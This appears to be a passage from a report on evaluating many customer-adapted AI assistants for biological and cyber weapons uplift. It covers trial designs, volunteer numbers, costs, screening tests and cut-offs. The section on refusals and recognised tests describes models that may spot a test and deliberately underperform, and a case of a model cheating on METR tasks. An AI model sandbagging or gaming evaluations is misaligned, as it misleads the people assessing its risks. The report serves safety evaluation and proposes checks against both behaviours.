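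Experts rated the model's instruction as equal to an expert's in 19% of plans in biology and 69% in chemistry, with the other two fields in between. Yet the model gave no material uplift in chemistry, so a developer with only the expert ratings could have wrongly concluded that it did.

Nobody spent a second day revising a plan without the model, so part of any improvement in the revised plans may come from the extra day. The extra day is unlikely to have produced the radiological result by itself, because Amazon also required an improvement in new plans. A programme that copies the design should still add a group that revises without AI.

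Grading probably accounts for most of the expense of such a study. The group sizes in the paper add up to 531 participants, slightly more than its stated total. Of these, 178 wrote two plans and 353 wrote one, for a total of 709 plans. Two technical experts and two operational experts, who specialized in security and terrorism, rated each plan, and Amazon brought in one or two more experts when the ratings were far apart. At four to six ratings per plan, that makes about 2,800 to 4,300 ratings. The paper lists 46 technical and 32 operational experts in one place but 67 experts in total in another, so each expert rated an average of about 36 to 63 plans.

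If each rating took an hour, which may be a low guess for a plan with many parts, the grading took 2,800 to 4,300 expert hours and cost $425,000 to $640,000 at $150 an hour. A smaller study could compare the laboratory's assistant with its base state in biology alone. With 45 people in each group, it would produce 90 plans and 360 to 540 ratings. At an hour each, the ratings would take at least as much expert time as the high estimate for red-teaming one state. Gupta and colleagues suggest that AI systems could grade the plans first and experts could check the scores.

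Nobody carried out the plans, so the ratings are still predictions. They are better than a red-teamer's predictions in one respect, because the graders judged plans made with and without the model and did not know which were which.

### Computer tasks and a small laboratory study

Researchers can avoid needing a laboratory or graders by giving volunteers questions with known answers. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, used eight sets of biology tasks, including the Virology Capabilities Test, and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a scientific background answered the written questions over two months, alternating between working with and without AI. Another 47 people, who could program, mostly did one long task each, either with AI or without it.

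Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it (interval 2.63 to 6.87). This effect is much larger than the one Active Site found in the laboratory with models from the same period. Almost 90% of the participants reported little difficulty getting the information they wanted despite the models' safeguards, so refusals probably didn't distort the result much.

The design needs fewer people because each of the ten participants answered many questions under both conditions, which cancels out differences in ability. However, a different ten might have used the models better or worse. Zhang and colleagues also found that the models working alone often outscored the novices who were using them. A programme that runs a study like this should therefore also run the assistant alone on the same tasks. This costs only a few dollars per attempt and shows how much help the volunteers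 failed to get from the assistant.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot at the other extreme, in which ten staff members at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States tried to get bacteria to produce a harmless protein, a job of about three days. Three of the five people with OpenAI's o1 model succeeded on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If AI made no difference, a gap at least that large in AI's favour would still occur about one time in four. One more person in each group succeeded on a second attempt, bringing the totals to four of five with AI and two of five without, although the paper gives the latter as three.

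Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that uplift studies shouldn't aim for statistical significance, because people differ too much and the studies are too small. They recommend observing in detail where people get stuck, and splitting the work into parts that every volunteer attempts, even after failing an earlier part, so that an early mistake doesn't waste the rest of that person's time. Splitting the work would help any laboratory trial. Detailed observation is less useful for repeated testing, because deciding whether an assistant has become more dangerous since March requires a comparison whose result chance can't easily explain.

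All of these volunteers were beginners in the subject. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes the evidence on laboratory tasks as mixed and notes that the size of the benefit may depend on what the user already knows. The laboratory assistant's notes, which trained staff helped to create, may help another trained biologist most. A study with novices could miss this benefit, and a study with biologists would cost much more.

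### Comparing an assistant with its base state

Studies that need a group without AI are getting harder to run. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush et al., 2026) describes a METR experiment in which software developers did some tasks with AI and some without. More and more developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Those who stayed were probably the ones AI helped least, which makes AI look less useful than it is. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which put off others. Novices in a supervised laboratory are easier to keep away from AI. Only four of the 76 people in Active Site's control group reported occasionally using AI.

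A newer design omits the group without AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned people one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active work to speed up the same program for training AI models. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the Opus 4.6 group did in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times.

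The same design could compare the laboratory's assistant with its base state. The tester freezes a copy of the assistant, randomly gives each volunteer either that copy or the base state, and sets everyone the same task. The volunteers hand in their best answer at regular intervals, as in Zhang and colleagues' study, but here the interval is half an hour. The tester then finds how long the assistant's group took to match the base group's final score.

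This solves several problems. Everyone has AI, so nobody refuses to take part and volunteers have little reason to cheat. They needn't know which version they have, whereas they would know if one group had no AI. The assistant may reveal which version it is by mentioning its notes, but a novice who has never seen the notes is less likely to recognise this than an expert who has read them. People also get better at using AI each year, but a base group that works in the same week benefits equally.

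The design needs a task whose score rises steadily over a few hours. Making a program run faster is ideal, but growing cells is not, because a volunteer may have nothing to measure for days. For biology, the design probably works best with computer tasks such as troubleshooting a described experiment or analysing data.

It also measures only the difference between two AI systems, while danger thresholds concern how much a system helps compared with other tools. If an earlier trial has compared the base state with web search, a tester can multiply the two estimates. Suppose the base state raises success 1.42-fold, with Active Site's interval of 0.74 to 2.62, and the assistant raises it another 1.5-fold, with an interval of 1.0 to 2.25. The combined estimate is a 2.1-fold rise over web search, but its interval runs from about 1.0 to 4.5. Uncertainty about the base state adds to the uncertainty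 of every assistant's combined estimate, which is another reason to spend heavily on testing the base state.

The proposal *we need to get serious about uplift studies* argues for comparing each new model with the one before it in this way. It estimates a cost of roughly $10,000 per model for 50 hour-long tasks, and perhaps ten times as much with experts in a valuable field. Different people have to do the tasks each time, because anyone who has seen a task before will be faster. At $10,000 each, testing all 1,000 assistants would cost $10 million a round, while testing only the 20 most suspicious would cost $200,000.

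### How many volunteers a small change needs

For outcomes that are either success or failure, the number of people needed in each group is:

**n = (z_a + z_b)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²**

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, and z_a and z_b limit false alarms and misses as they did for question sets. Righetti gives a gain of 15 percentage points as an example of a larger effect that a future trial might find. Starting from 7%, close to the rate in Active Site's control group, that gain would bring the rate to 22%. Detecting it takes 7.85 × (0.0651 + 0.1716) ÷ 0.0225, or about 83 people per group. Telling 7% from 12% takes 536 per group, because the gap is one-third as large while the chance variation is almost as great.

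The first two rows below could describe either a system compared with web search or an assistant compared with a weak base state. In the last two, the base state already gives substantial help. The costs cover only the volunteers, at $5,000 each.

| Success rates in the two groups | People per group | Cost of both groups |
|---|---|---|
| 7% and 22% | 83 | $0.8 million |
| 7% and 12% | 536 | $5.4 million |
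| 22% and 37% | 141 | $1.4 million |
| 22% and 27% | 1,158 | $11.6 million |

A laboratory trial can detect a large jump in what people achieve with an assistant, but a trial big enough to detect a gain of five points would be too expensive for any realistic budget. Most changes from one quarter to the next are probably smaller than that. If a trial of normal size finds no difference between the laboratory's assistant in March and in June, it rules out only a large change.

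A test scored on a range of values needs fewer volunteers than one scored pass or fail. Suppose the assistant raises the average score on a task by half a standard deviation, enough to move a typical volunteer from the middle of the base group to ahead of about 69% of it. Detecting this takes 2 × 7.85 ÷ 0.5², or about 63 people per group. At $50 an hour for eight hours each, the volunteers in the two groups cost about $50,000 in total.

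The study needs even fewer people if each volunteer uses both versions, doing one task with the assistant and a different task with the base state, in random order. If a person's two scores have a correlation of 0.7, the study needs 7.85 × 2 × (1 − 0.7) ÷ 0.5², or about 19 people in total instead of 126, at a cost of about $15,000. The correlation is a guess, and it could be much lower if the two tasks test different skills. People may also learn something from the assistant that helps them with their second task, which would make the two versions look more alike than they are.

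Counting completed steps gives a finer score for a laboratory trial, but the score is useful only if it predicts the outcome that matters. In Active Site's trial, the AI group was ahead at almost every step but did not finish the core tasks more often. With only nine finishers, this could easily be chance. It could also mean that AI helps people through the easy steps and leaves them stuck at the hard ones. Until larger trials settle this, a rise in completed steps is a good reason to examine an assistant more closely, but not enough to conclude that it has crossed a threshold.

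### When the assistant learns during the study

A trial compares groups on the assumption that everyone in a group gets the same thing. This assumption may not hold even for ordinary models. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that the same model refused more requests after an update, and that the team could no longer get the older version. Active Site's participants gained access to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 partway through, and Zhang and colleagues added Claude Opus 4 halfway through collecting data. If a change reaches everyone at once, the comparison between groups may still be fair, but the result applies to a series of systems.

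An assistant that saves memories is harder to evaluate. If 80 volunteers share one copy, someone may discover in the second week why their cells keep dying, and the assistant will store the answer and pass it on to the other 79. The volunteers' results would then no longer be independent, as the usual formulas assume, and those formulas would make the study's estimate look much more precise than it is. Volunteers who joined late would also be using a different assistant from the one the first volunteers used.

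The simplest remedy is to use a read-only copy of the assistant, as in the automated tests, so that the study measures only what the assistant had learned beforehand. This is the right way to find out whether the assistant has become more dangerous than its base state. In a long study, though, it underestimates what a determined person could do, because a real user's assistant would remember earlier failures. Volunteers can partly make up for this by keeping their own notes and pasting them in.

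The other option is to give each volunteer a private copy that starts from the same frozen state and then learns only from that person. This keeps the results independent and is closer to real use. Eighty copies take almost no storage if memory is stored as text, but if the assistant trains its weights, the developer has to run 80 separate training processes and keep all 80 sets of weights for anyone to be able to check the results later.

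Private copies also affect the comparison with the base state. If the assistant can save memories during the study, the base state should be able to as well, starting from an empty memory. After eight weeks, each copy of the base state will have its own notes on the same tasks, and much of the laboratory assistant's head start may be gone. A tester who measures only the final result could then miss an advantage that was large in the first week. Recording progress every week avoids this and shows how fast the base state catches up, which indicates how easily an attacker could create a similar assistant from scratch.

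With either method, the developer has to keep the shared model, its filters and its software unchanged until the last volunteer finishes. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees wanted AI companies to provide this kind of fixed, labelled version. Outside researchers have to negotiate for one, while a developer testing its own assistants can keep the old version running.

### Pooled trials and continuous recruitment

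Because a good trial can't be completed in the days or weeks before a model's release, Righetti proposes running trials on a separate schedule, perhaps twice a year, each with several models. AI companies could share the cost, or government AI institutes could run the trials. Between trials, developers would keep using cheaper tests, and the trials would help show how far those tests can be trusted.

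Pooling saves money because the groups share the fixed cost and the base state's volunteers. The figures below use the earlier estimates of $1.1 million in fixed costs and $5,000 per volunteer, with 83 people in each group.

| Assistants in one trial | Volunteers, including the base group | Total cost | Cost per assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 166 | $2.0 million | $2.0 million |
| 5 | 498 | $3.6 million | $0.7 million |
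| 10 | 913 | $5.7 million | $0.6 million |

Each assistant needs its own 83 volunteers, so the cost per assistant can't fall below $415,000. Testing all 1,000 assistants this way would cost at least $415 million and take 83,000 people. The larger trials may also cost more than the table shows, because Active Site fitted 153 people into a morning and an afternoon session, and a trial with 913 would need about six times the space. Guarding against false alarms across five assistants, as in the question-set calculations, would raise each group from 83 people to about 123 and the total for five assistants to $4.8 million. But a second trial could save money by reusing the first one's tasks and procedures.

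Righetti considers money a smaller obstacle than finding people who can run such trials well. This is a strong argument for a permanent team, which would not have to spend another year learning how to run them. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested shared libraries of tasks, so that each organisation doesn't have to develop its own.

Righetti says the proposal suits only releases that a developer can meaningfully reverse. If a trial finds that a model available only through the developer's own service is too helpful, the developer can tighten its safeguards, and a few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. The proposal is unsuitable for models whose weights anyone can download, or when the possible harm is too great or the next trial is too far away.

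Adapted states on a developer's own service meet the condition better than new models do. The developer can restore the laboratory's assistant to an earlier copy, or block its help with certain subjects, without affecting the other 999 customers. It can do so as soon as a cheaper test raises suspicion, and lift the block if the trial finds nothing. The developer can't take back a model that the customer runs itself, or notes and skill files that the customer has downloaded, so those assistants should be tested without waiting for the next pooled trial.

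If an assistant starts to look suspicious just after a trial has begun, the next trial won't start for 26 weeks and will take another eight weeks to finish. The average delay is 13 + 8 = 21 weeks, not counting analysis.

In a footnote, Righetti also mentions a continuous trial, in which the team keeps recruiting participants and observes them as new models come out. Suppose 20 volunteers start every week and stay for eight weeks, so that the laboratory holds 160 people at a time, about as many as Active Site's did. If half use the base state and half use one suspicious assistant, filling both groups takes a little over eight weeks, and the last volunteers finish eight weeks later. The result arrives after about 16 weeks, five weeks sooner than the average for twice-yearly trials and 18 weeks sooner than the worst case.

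Continuous recruitment costs more per assistant than pooled trials. A year's 1,040 volunteers would cost $5.2 million, and if the permanent team and laboratory cost another $1.1 million, the total is $6.3 million for about six assistants. Two pooled trials of five assistants each would test ten for a total of $7.2 million. The base state's volunteers also have to work during the same weeks as the assistant's. Reusing results from a base group that finished six months earlier would save money, but people's skill with AI may have changed since then, and researchers could mistake that change for something the assistant had learned.

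## Choosing cheap tests for screening

No programme can give 1,000 assistants 40 hours of expert time each, every quarter, so evaluators need a cheap test to choose which assistants the experts examine. Many automated tests are cheap enough, but developers designed most of them to describe a new model. A test that does this well can still be poor at identifying the few assistants that have changed.

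### What a screening test has to do

A screening test runs on every state in every round, so its marginal cost matters most. At $300 per state, testing 1,000 assistants four times a year costs $1.2 million. The same money would pay for 200 expert exercises at the low estimate of $6,000 each.

The test also has to be sensitive to what adaptation changes. An assistant given notes on one laboratory procedure has changed only in that narrow area, and a test that doesn't cover the area won't detect the change, however often the tester repeats it. The base state has to score low enough to leave room for a higher score, and the test has to miss few dangerous states.

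Finally, a screening test should give an unchanged assistant about the same score each time. When Anthropic updated its software for the Virology Capabilities Test to support newer models' reasoning settings, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 59% to 55% and Claude Mythos 5's rose from 56% to 59%, reversing their order. Anthropic doesn't consider these differences meaningful for its CB-1 threshold, which is reasonable when judging a whole model. But a tester looking for a 3-point gain between March and June could easily mistake the effect of a software update for a real gain. Retesting the base state in the same round guards against this.

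A single test is unlikely to meet all these requirements for every assistant. Questions narrow enough to detect the effect of the laboratory's notes will miss the effect of the security firm's scripts.

### Where to set the cut-off

Suppose a programme flags any assistant whose score exceeds the base state's by more than a set amount. Ten of the 1,000 assistants are dangerous. The measured change in score averages zero for the 990 harmless assistants and 6 points for the dangerous ones, with a standard deviation of 2 points in each group.

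| Cut-off | Dangerous assistants flagged (of 10) | Harmless assistants flagged (of 990) | Expert hours on false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 9.8 | 157 | 6,300 |
| 4 points | 8.4 | 23 | 900 |

The lower cut-off catches 1.4 more dangerous assistants on average and takes about 5,400 more expert hours, or about 4,000 hours ($590,000) for each additional dangerous assistant found. The best cut-off would be 4 points or higher if the only concern were wasted hours, and below 2 if it were missing dangerous assistants.

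To weigh the two, let p be the chance that an assistant is dangerous given its score, C the cost of a full assessment, and M the expected harm from leaving a dangerous assistant in use. Escalation is worthwhile when:

**p > C ÷ M**

If C is $6,000 and M is $10 million, the programme should escalate any assistant with more than a 0.06% chance of being dangerous. M is hard to estimate, but for biological weapons it could be far higher, which would lower the cut-off further. However, there are usually too few experts to assess every assistant above that cut-off. With 2,000 expert hours per round, a programme can assess 50 assistants, so it has to raise the cut-off until only the 50 most likely to be dangerous are escalated.

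The right cut-off also depends on what happens after a flag. If a flag leads to a second automated test, a false alarm costs a few hundred dollars and the cut-off can be very low. If a flag blocks the laboratory's assistant from helping with legitimate work, the cut-off should be higher.

### Questions about hazardous knowledge

The best-known public set is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) explain in *The WMDP Benchmark* that its four-option questions cover knowledge that precedes, is closely related to or forms part of dangerous information, so that publishing them reveals little that is dangerous. The original 4,157 questions cost over $200,000 to write, or about $50 each, compared with about $1,240 for each question in the Virology Capabilities Test. The current biology set has 1,273 questions and the chemistry set has 408.

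The questions are also cheap to run. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes scoring the chemistry set by likelihood, where software compares the probabilities the model assigns to the four answers, so the model doesn't have to write anything. If each question takes 500 input tokens at $8 per million, one pass through both sets costs about $7, or $40 with the laboratory's 50,000 tokens of cached notes. This method requires access to the model's probabilities and may understate what a model can work out when it has time to reason.

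Li, Pan and colleagues designed WMDP so that low scores would be more informative than high ones. A model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack, but one with a high score isn't necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to combine its knowledge into the sequence of steps needed to make a weapon. WMDP is therefore best suited to ruling states out, but current models score too high to be ruled out this way. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives scores of 78% to 86% in biology and 65% to 77% in chemistry for four models.

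Some of those points come from guessing. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes a stricter version of the biology set that removes the questions three other models could answer from the options alone, leaving 868 of the 1,273 questions. A programme that uses WMDP should use the stricter version, since the guessable questions add cost and measure little of what an assistant has learned.

WMDP would probably detect an assistant that a developer had retrained on a broad range of biology or chemistry papers. It would miss most stored procedures and nearly all saved tools and scripts.

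### Laboratory troubleshooting questions

The Virology Capabilities Test is closer to what the laboratory's assistant has been learning, because each question describes an experiment that went wrong. Running the test five times costs a few hundred dollars per state. SecureBio found that GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on it and about the same on an updated version that is harder to answer with shortcuts, which suggests that the model doesn't rely much on shortcuts.

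Notes on failed experiments can raise the score only if the questions cover the same subject. Biological ability can change unevenly across subjects. On SecureBio's other question sets, GPT-6.2 Astra did modestly better than earlier models on human pathogens, but worse on molecular biology and on a set of highly specialised questions. The laboratory's assistant should therefore be tested on the subjects it works on, even if other assistants are given a different test.

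Expert scores also make poor cut-offs, because how models compare with experts varies so much between tests. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports two tests of laboratory troubleshooting. Every OpenAI model in the comparison beat the human average of 40% on virology questions, but all of them scored below the median expert's 42% on 108 open-ended questions about published laboratory protocols. A screening rule that flagged any model scoring better than an expert would have flagged all the models on the first test and none on the second.

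### Short cyber tasks

In a short cyber task, the system might look for a flaw in a small program and try to exploit it. Each run costs a few dollars, so running a few dozen tasks costs hundreds of dollars per state. These tasks can detect the benefit of the security firm's saved scripts if the assistant has its usual tools during the test.

The main weakness of short tasks is that strong models already solve most of them. According to Epoch AI, in the first comparisons of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, scores on many of the benchmarks were close to the maximum, so they did not show that Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits. Some of the scores also came from an early version of Mythos Preview that was much weaker than the later one. A programme with 1,000 versions of one model could confuse versions more easily, so it should record which frozen copy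 produced each score.

A low token limit can also hide ability. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate* reports that AISI now tests models at several token budgets and treats a result as meaningful only once a larger budget no longer increases what the model can do. Doing this for every assistant would make screening too expensive, but a tester could find a suitable budget on the base state and check it on a few assistants. AISI also found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on about 10 to 30% of tasks. If models can improve overall while getting worse on that many tasks, a handful of tasks is too few for screening.

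### General scores and harmless tasks

A general ability score combines results from many subjects. It would detect training that made the whole model stronger, but giving the model a laboratory's notes on cell cultures would hardly change it. The score is therefore useful mainly for states with changed weights.

Harmless tasks that need the same skills as dangerous work are more promising. An ordinary model has little reason to refuse them, and outsiders can write and grade them without handling dangerous information. Turner describes several that OpenAI used for GPT-6.2 Astra:

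- Bio-Probe has 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics. The model estimates the probability that each experiment supports a given hypothesis.
- EUREKA-Bench has the model develop new methods for prediction problems in computational biology. It grades the accuracy of the method and its novelty separately.
- A simulated laboratory exercise from Sequitur Research has the model modify the DNA of three harmless organisms, including running the instruments and recovering from mistakes.

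Bio-Probe has only 21 results, too few to detect modest changes in one assistant. The laboratory exercise would probably be most sensitive to stored procedures, but OpenAI has not yet set a score for it that would cause concern.

The nearest public evidence on what memory adds comes from a harmless task of this kind. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1 on a task from Dyno Therapeutics in which a model studies measurements of RNA sequences, predicts the results for new sequences and designs better ones. In one version, the model also received eight scored reports on an older model's earlier attempts, which resembles an assistant having notes on its past work. With these reports, three earlier Claude models improved on every measure but one, and Mythos 5.1 improved on all of them.

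However, the models with the reports also had 24 hours of tool use instead of two, and two million tokens instead of one million, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the reports. A programme could run both versions with the same time and token limits, and replace the eight reports with the assistant's own notes. If a million tokens cost at most $40, eight attempts of a million tokens each would cost up to $320 per assistant, plus GPU time.

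Developers change these tests often, which makes it hard to compare rounds. In June, OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) included a DNA design test with 550 prompts, and software could grade the answers. The model scored well below the level OpenAI considered significant, so later models had plenty of room to score higher. By October, OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) no longer listed that test and had four new biology tests. A programme needs its own copy of any test it adopts, and has to keep running it after the developer drops it.

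Even a good harmless task can miss danger. An assistant could learn facts about a particular pathogen without getting any better at designing RNA.

### Plans graded by AI

An assistant can also write a complete plan for a fictional scenario, and a second model can score the plan against a list of criteria. If each plan takes 20,000 output tokens, ten plans cost about $8 on GPT-6.2 Astra, and grading might bring the total to a few tens of dollars. A stored procedure should help with this test, because a plan has to connect many steps.

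Anthropic intends to drop a SecureBio test in which models try to get past the safety checks of companies that make DNA. It doubts that a good score means the designs would work. The automatic grading could also reject some valid approaches and pass some designs that wouldn't work.

An AI grader might handle a full plan no better. Experts who worked with Mythos 5.1 found guessed quantities and errors of scale by a factor of ten or more. Users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of these errors than those who didn't. A grader built on a similar model may accept the same guesses. If the laboratory's notes replace a guessed quantity with the correct one, the plan improves in the way that matters most, but the grader may not raise its score. The grader may also give a higher score to an assistant whose notes only make its plans longer and more confident.

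### Simulated novices

A simulated novice is a model that plays a beginner and asks the assistant for help with a task. The tester compares how far the novice gets with the assistant's adapted state and with its base state, as in an uplift study but without human volunteers. At about 50 cents per reply, twenty 40-reply conversations cost around $400 in total.

A model playing a novice usually knows far too much biology. Unlearning, which alters a model to remove specific knowledge, might solve this. Li, Pan and colleagues developed an unlearning method that lowered models' scores on WMDP while mostly preserving their general abilities. A model treated this way could play someone who is intelligent but knows little about viruses.

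A simulated novice would still behave differently from a person. Many volunteers in Active Site's trial never showed the AI a photograph, whereas a simulated novice will show one whenever its instructions suggest it. It also can't do physical work, so it can't show whether someone could carry out the advice. Until somebody checks them against real novices on the same tasks, simulated novices are better used as a second test than as the only one.

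| Test | What it measures | Rough price per state | Likely to detect | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP | Knowledge close to dangerous topics | Tens of dollars | Retraining on a broad literature | Stored procedures, tools |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Solving problems in experiments | Hundreds of dollars | Notes or training on the same subjects | Gains in other subjects, long tasks |
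| Short cyber tasks | Finding and exploiting small flaws | Hundreds of dollars | Saved scripts and tools | Long attacks |
| General ability scores | Broad ability | Tens to hundreds of dollars | Training that improves the whole model | Nearly all stored notes |
| Harmless tasks with the same skills | Research, design and laboratory skills | Hundreds of dollars | Stored methods, new tools, retraining | Specific dangerous facts |
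| AI-graded plans | Connecting steps into a plan | Tens of dollars | Stored procedures | Corrections that the grader can't recognise |
| Simulated novices | Guiding a beginner | Hundreds of dollars | Clearer or more active guidance | Hands-on difficulties, notes nobody asks about |

### A stored procedure and a specialist literature

Suppose the laboratory's assistant has saved a worked procedure for a difficult cell culture. In a simulated ten-step task, the base state has a 95% chance of getting each of the eight easy steps right and a 40% chance on each of the two hard ones, so it completes the task 0.95⁸ × 0.4² ≈ 11% of the time. With the saved procedure, the chance on each hard step rises to 90%, and the assistant completes the task 54% of the time.

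The question sets would show almost none of this. The WMDP score should not change. If three of the 322 questions in the Virology Capabilities Test concern this kind of culture, and the chance of answering each correctly rises from 40% to 90%, the assistant gets 1.5 more questions right on average. That raises its score by about half a percentage point, but the test can reliably detect only changes of about 5 points or more.

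Detecting the rise from 11% to 54% on the long task takes about 15 runs of each version. At $21.50 per run, this costs about $320 for the assistant, slightly more than the $277 for five passes of the virology questions. For this assistant, the long task is the better use of the money, provided the tester chose a task that needs the procedure.

Retraining tends to have a broader effect. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 is a real example of an adapted state with changed weights, which OpenAI made by continuing to train GPT-5.5 on life sciences data. It scored 63.2% on OpenAI's Labwork Bench, which tests how changes to a laboratory protocol affect the result, compared with 55.8% for GPT-5.5. If a fifth of the answers changed, about 280 questions would be enough to detect a gain of that size.

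GPT-Rosalind-5.5 matched or beat GPT-5.5 on every biology risk test except the virology questions. OpenAI had not trained it specifically on virology. Screening with only those questions would have missed the model's improvement at laboratory work.

Testers usually know how a state has changed and can choose the test accordingly. They should give a state with new weights question sets on several subjects, and a state with new notes, skills or tools at least one long task related to its work.

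### When every assistant beats the experts

Saturation is the main reason a screening test fails. On the Virology Capabilities Test, Anthropic treats any score at or above the experts' average of 22.1% as notable. Mythos 5.1 scored 58%, so an assistant built on it would have to score 36 points lower to avoid being referred to experts. All 1,000 assistants would therefore be referred, which would give the test perfect sensitivity but leave the experts with 40,000 hours of work per round.

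Although the fixed cut-off no longer works, the virology questions can still measure a gain over the base state. But the tester can't tell from such a gain how close the assistant is to a danger threshold.

If scores are near the maximum, finer scoring sometimes helps to tell models apart. Anthropic used to score the RNA task on the model's predictions for all sequences and on its single best design. It found that predictions for the top 5% of sequences and the median score of all designs distinguished recent models better. A tester who has kept the models' answers can often rescore them this way without paying for new runs.

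### Screening for the next threshold

A better response to saturation may be to stop testing for a threshold that the base state has probably crossed. Anthropic first took this approach in 2025, when it gave Claude Opus 4 stronger protections because it could not clearly rule out that the model had reached the danger threshold, as Epoch AI describes. In 2026, it treated several models as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, including Mythos 5 in June, Opus 5 in July, and Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 in September. In August 2026, OpenAI similarly treated its updated GPT-5.6 models as having High capability in both biology and cybersecurity.

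Anthropic's protections for Mythos 5.1 include real-time filters, controls on who is exempt from them, rewards for people who report weaknesses, and security against theft of the model's weights. If these protections cover every assistant built on the model, finding that one assistant has reached CB-1 would change nothing. A developer in this position could drop the quarterly virology questions and save about $1.1 million a year. It would still need to find out whether any assistant has reached CB-2, the threshold for new weapons.

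This only works if the safeguards cover every state, and the riskiest customers are the most likely exceptions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same model, but Mythos has looser safeguards and organisations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply to use it. The contract laboratory might well be one of these organisations. For GPT-Rosalind-5.5, OpenAI relies mainly on vetting its customers and doesn't block unsafe answers in real time. The programme should record which safeguards apply to each assistant and test that they work. Assistants without the standard safeguards need a separate decision about whether their other protections are strong enough.

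Cheap tests are less suited to CB-2. Mythos 5.1 already matches the best people in the US labour market on the RNA task, yet Anthropic concluded that it had not reached CB-2. Anthropic's reasons came mostly from people who had worked with the model and found that it rarely had new ideas, accepted weak plans too readily, sometimes misreported what studies had found, and gave estimates without saying how uncertain they were.

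A screening test for CB-2 would have to detect an assistant that had overcome some of these weaknesses, and stored experience could plausibly help it do so. For example, the laboratory's notes on what went wrong might make its assistant's plans less optimistic, but they seem less likely to make it inventive. EUREKA-Bench addresses the lack of inventiveness by grading novelty separately, though OpenAI still describes the test as exploratory.

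It is also unclear what score should count as a warning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 has not reached CB-2, but asks what higher result would have changed it. In the exercise behind that decision, no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. In a full assessment, experts can weigh such a result against everything else they know, but for an automated screen, the programme must choose a threshold before it sees the scores.

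One option is to use a stronger model's scores as the cut-off. Anthropic concluded that Claude Sonnet 5 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research because it did worse than Mythos 5 on every automated test. Similarly, an assistant built on a smaller model could pass if it scored lower on every test than a stronger model that experts had already cleared. This rule is cautious, because an assistant with a 90% chance of scoring lower on each of eight independent tests would pass all eight only 43% of the time. The rule doesn't cover abilities that the tests don't measure, and it can't be used for assistants built on the strongest model.

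### Refusals and recognised tests

A state can also pass because its score understates its ability. Suppose the base state refuses 20 of the 322 virology questions and gets 60% of the others right, so its total score is 56%. The laboratory's assistant gets 66% right when it answers, but it refuses 60 questions. Its total score is 54%, so it seems slightly weaker than the base state.

SecureBio avoids this by leaving refused questions out of its scores, which would give 60% and 66% here. The correction works well if the refused questions are about as hard as the rest. If the assistant refuses mainly the questions closest to weapons work, its score measures only its knowledge of safer subjects. A programme should therefore escalate an assistant that refuses many more questions than its base state, or retest it as a variant without safeguards.

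Anthropic suspects that some of the weaknesses its experts saw in Mythos 5.1 were more pronounced in the version they used, which had no safeguards. A tester who compares an assistant with its base state should remove the safeguards from both, so that any weakness this causes affects both scores.

A model that recognises a test is harder to deal with, because it may deliberately answer poorly without refusing. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Stored memory could make recognition more likely. For example, an accountancy assistant that has handled only invoices for six months might recognise 322 questions about viruses as a test.

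Testers can write questions that look like the assistant's normal work, but this is slow for 1,000 different jobs. A cheaper check is to include harmless questions of similar difficulty. If the assistant matches its base state on those but does much worse on the hazardous ones, the programme should treat the drop as a warning sign and send the assistant to the experts. This check fails if the assistant holds back equally on both kinds of question, or holds back just enough to hide a gain.

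Recognising a test can also lead a model to cheat, which makes its score too high or impossible to interpret. *Five Things* (2026) describes METR's attempt to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. The estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted attempts that involved cheating as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of the three estimates reliable. A programme has to choose one of these scoring rules before its first round and keep to it. Someone also has to read enough transcripts to notice when an assistant has started to cheat.

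## Checking cheap tests against full assessments

A cheap test saves expert time only if it flags the states that a full assessment would find dangerous. Testers can check this by giving both tests to the same systems and counting how often the results match. Few released models have been given both, and no published study appears to have compared the two on adapted states, so a programme has to start from comparisons between different models.

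### Measuring agreement

Suppose 40 systems take a question set and then go through a full assessment, which finds ten of them dangerous.

| | Dangerous in the full assessment | Not dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Question set flags the system | 9 | 6 |
| Question set passes the system | 1 | 24 |

The question set catches 9 of the 10 dangerous systems and correctly passes 24 of the other 30, so its sensitivity is 90% and its specificity is 80%. With so few systems, the 95% intervals are wide, running from about 55% to nearly 100% for sensitivity and from 61% to 92% for specificity. The question set could be missing almost half of all dangerous systems.

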